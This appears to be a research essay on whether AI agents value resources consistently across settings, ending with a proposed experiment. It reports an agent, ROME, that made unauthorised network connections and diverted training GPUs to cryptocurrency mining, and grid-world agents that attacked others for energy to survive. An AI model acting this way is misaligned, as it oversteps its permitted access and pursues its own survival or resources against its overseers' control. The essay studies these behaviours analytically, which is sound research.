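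The closest comparison between the two settings comes from early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs of the original simulation, but its successor, Sonnet 3.7, lost money in Anthropic's office soon afterwards. A lack of general ability seems an unlikely reason, since Sonnet 3.7 was the newer model. But the office was harder, because the customers were real people who enjoyed tricking the model. That difficulty could explain the loss just as well as values that depend on the setting.

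### Gathering energy to survive

Some experiments don't instruct agents to gather anything. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models on a grid where an agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and died if it ran out. Agents could collect or share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt contained these rules but no goal.

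When energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of it and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Stopping makes sense for an agent that values energy only for survival and reproduction, because more energy would be of little use at that point. By contrast, the key-collecting agent described earlier kept gathering keys after it had enough.

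Masumori and Ikegami created scarcity by putting two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its attacks in the original version reflected a genuine survival instinct. Both versions may instead have activated responses learned from human writing, one from stories about survival and the other from games. Judging by the percentages, each version probably had only six trials, so the drop would be from five attacks to one. A difference that large between two groups of six would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked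 equally often in both versions.

Another experiment gave the agents a task, which was to fetch treasure from the north of the grid within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini complied half the time. The results below are for runs where poison lay in the way and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal.

| Model | Attacked when energy was scarce | Went for the treasure through poison |
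|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% |

If each model placed a fixed value on its own survival, the models most willing to kill for energy should also have been the most reluctant to enter the poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials and always walked into the poison when it had a task. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away but usually refused to risk its life for the treasure.

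The models may still have valued survival consistently despite these differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro may give instructions priority over staying alive, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may object to killing. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also avoid the poison if it expected to die on the way. But the results show that a model's willingness to fight for a resource in one setting is a poor predictor of how well it will protect itself in another.

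### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) gives the clearest account of an AI agent turning compute into a source of money without instructions. It is a technical report on ROME, an open-source agent for programming and other computer tasks. During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the developers' servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, but the alerts recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

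The developers found that the agent had made unauthorised network connections and diverted some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. The developers describe the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of using tools autonomously under reinforcement learning.

This looks like what the coherence view predicts, because mining exchanges compute for something that can buy almost anything. An agent with a lasting use for money would have a reason to mine whenever it had spare compute. But it would also need to be able to keep the proceeds and spend them later, and mining alone doesn't show that the agent planned to do so.

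ROME could also have been repeating a learned routine. The text that language models are trained on probably includes instructions for mining cryptocurrency and accounts of intruders who mine on other people's servers. An agent with powerful processors and a command line is in a situation similar to those. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened the routine by accident. ROME's training gives credit to whole stretches of interaction, so if the agent mined during an attempt that also completed its task, the reward might have reinforced both. This would be most likely if wasting processor time didn't lower the reward.

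A devaluation test like the one for rats could help distinguish these explanations. In a sealed environment, researchers could tell the agent that the currency had become worthless and see whether it kept mining. They could also offer it an easier way to earn the same amount. If it valued money, it should switch to the easier way and also look for money in jobs unrelated to servers.

### A test that could separate the explanations

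Andon Labs has tested Claude Fable 5 alone, against rival shops and in other business simulations, which gives some idea of how its conduct carries over between these settings. But the agent was supposed to make money in all of them. To find out whether a model has a standing valuation of a resource, researchers would need to test the same model with the same resource in several settings, without telling it to gather that resource.

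Suppose a model works on a coding task, runs a shop and answers questions in a chat. It can spend compute credits from a single account in all three jobs, and it remembers the balance. Each job occasionally offers a permitted way to earn a few extra credits for a little effort, and the instructions never mention earning them. In a second version, the researchers tell the model to collect as many credits as it can. The table shows what each explanation predicts for coding and the shop if only coding resembles the settings where training rewarded thrift.

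| Explanation | Coding, no instruction | Shop, no instruction | Told to collect credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valuation of credits everywhere | Earns them | Earns them | Earns them in both |
| Values tied to coding | Earns them | Ignores them | Earns them in both |
| Obedience only | Ignores them | Ignores them | Earns them in both |
| One valuation, but little skill in the shop | Earns them | Tries but mostly fails | Mostly fails in the shop |

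The version with the instruction measures the model's skill in each setting. Say that without it, the model earned 60% of the available credits in coding and 20% in the shop. If it could earn 90% in coding and 30% in the shop when told to try, then it earned two thirds of what it could in both, and the gap wouldn't show that it cares more about credits in coding. If it could earn 90% in both, skill wouldn't explain the gap.

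The offers should also require the same effort in each job, because a model that tends to avoid dull work could skip them for that reason. In some runs, the credits should expire before the model can use them, to check whether it collects them out of habit in any setting. Finally, the researchers would need to make the jobs realistic enough that the model doesn't treat them as a test, or at least make sure that it is equally likely to treat each of the three as one.
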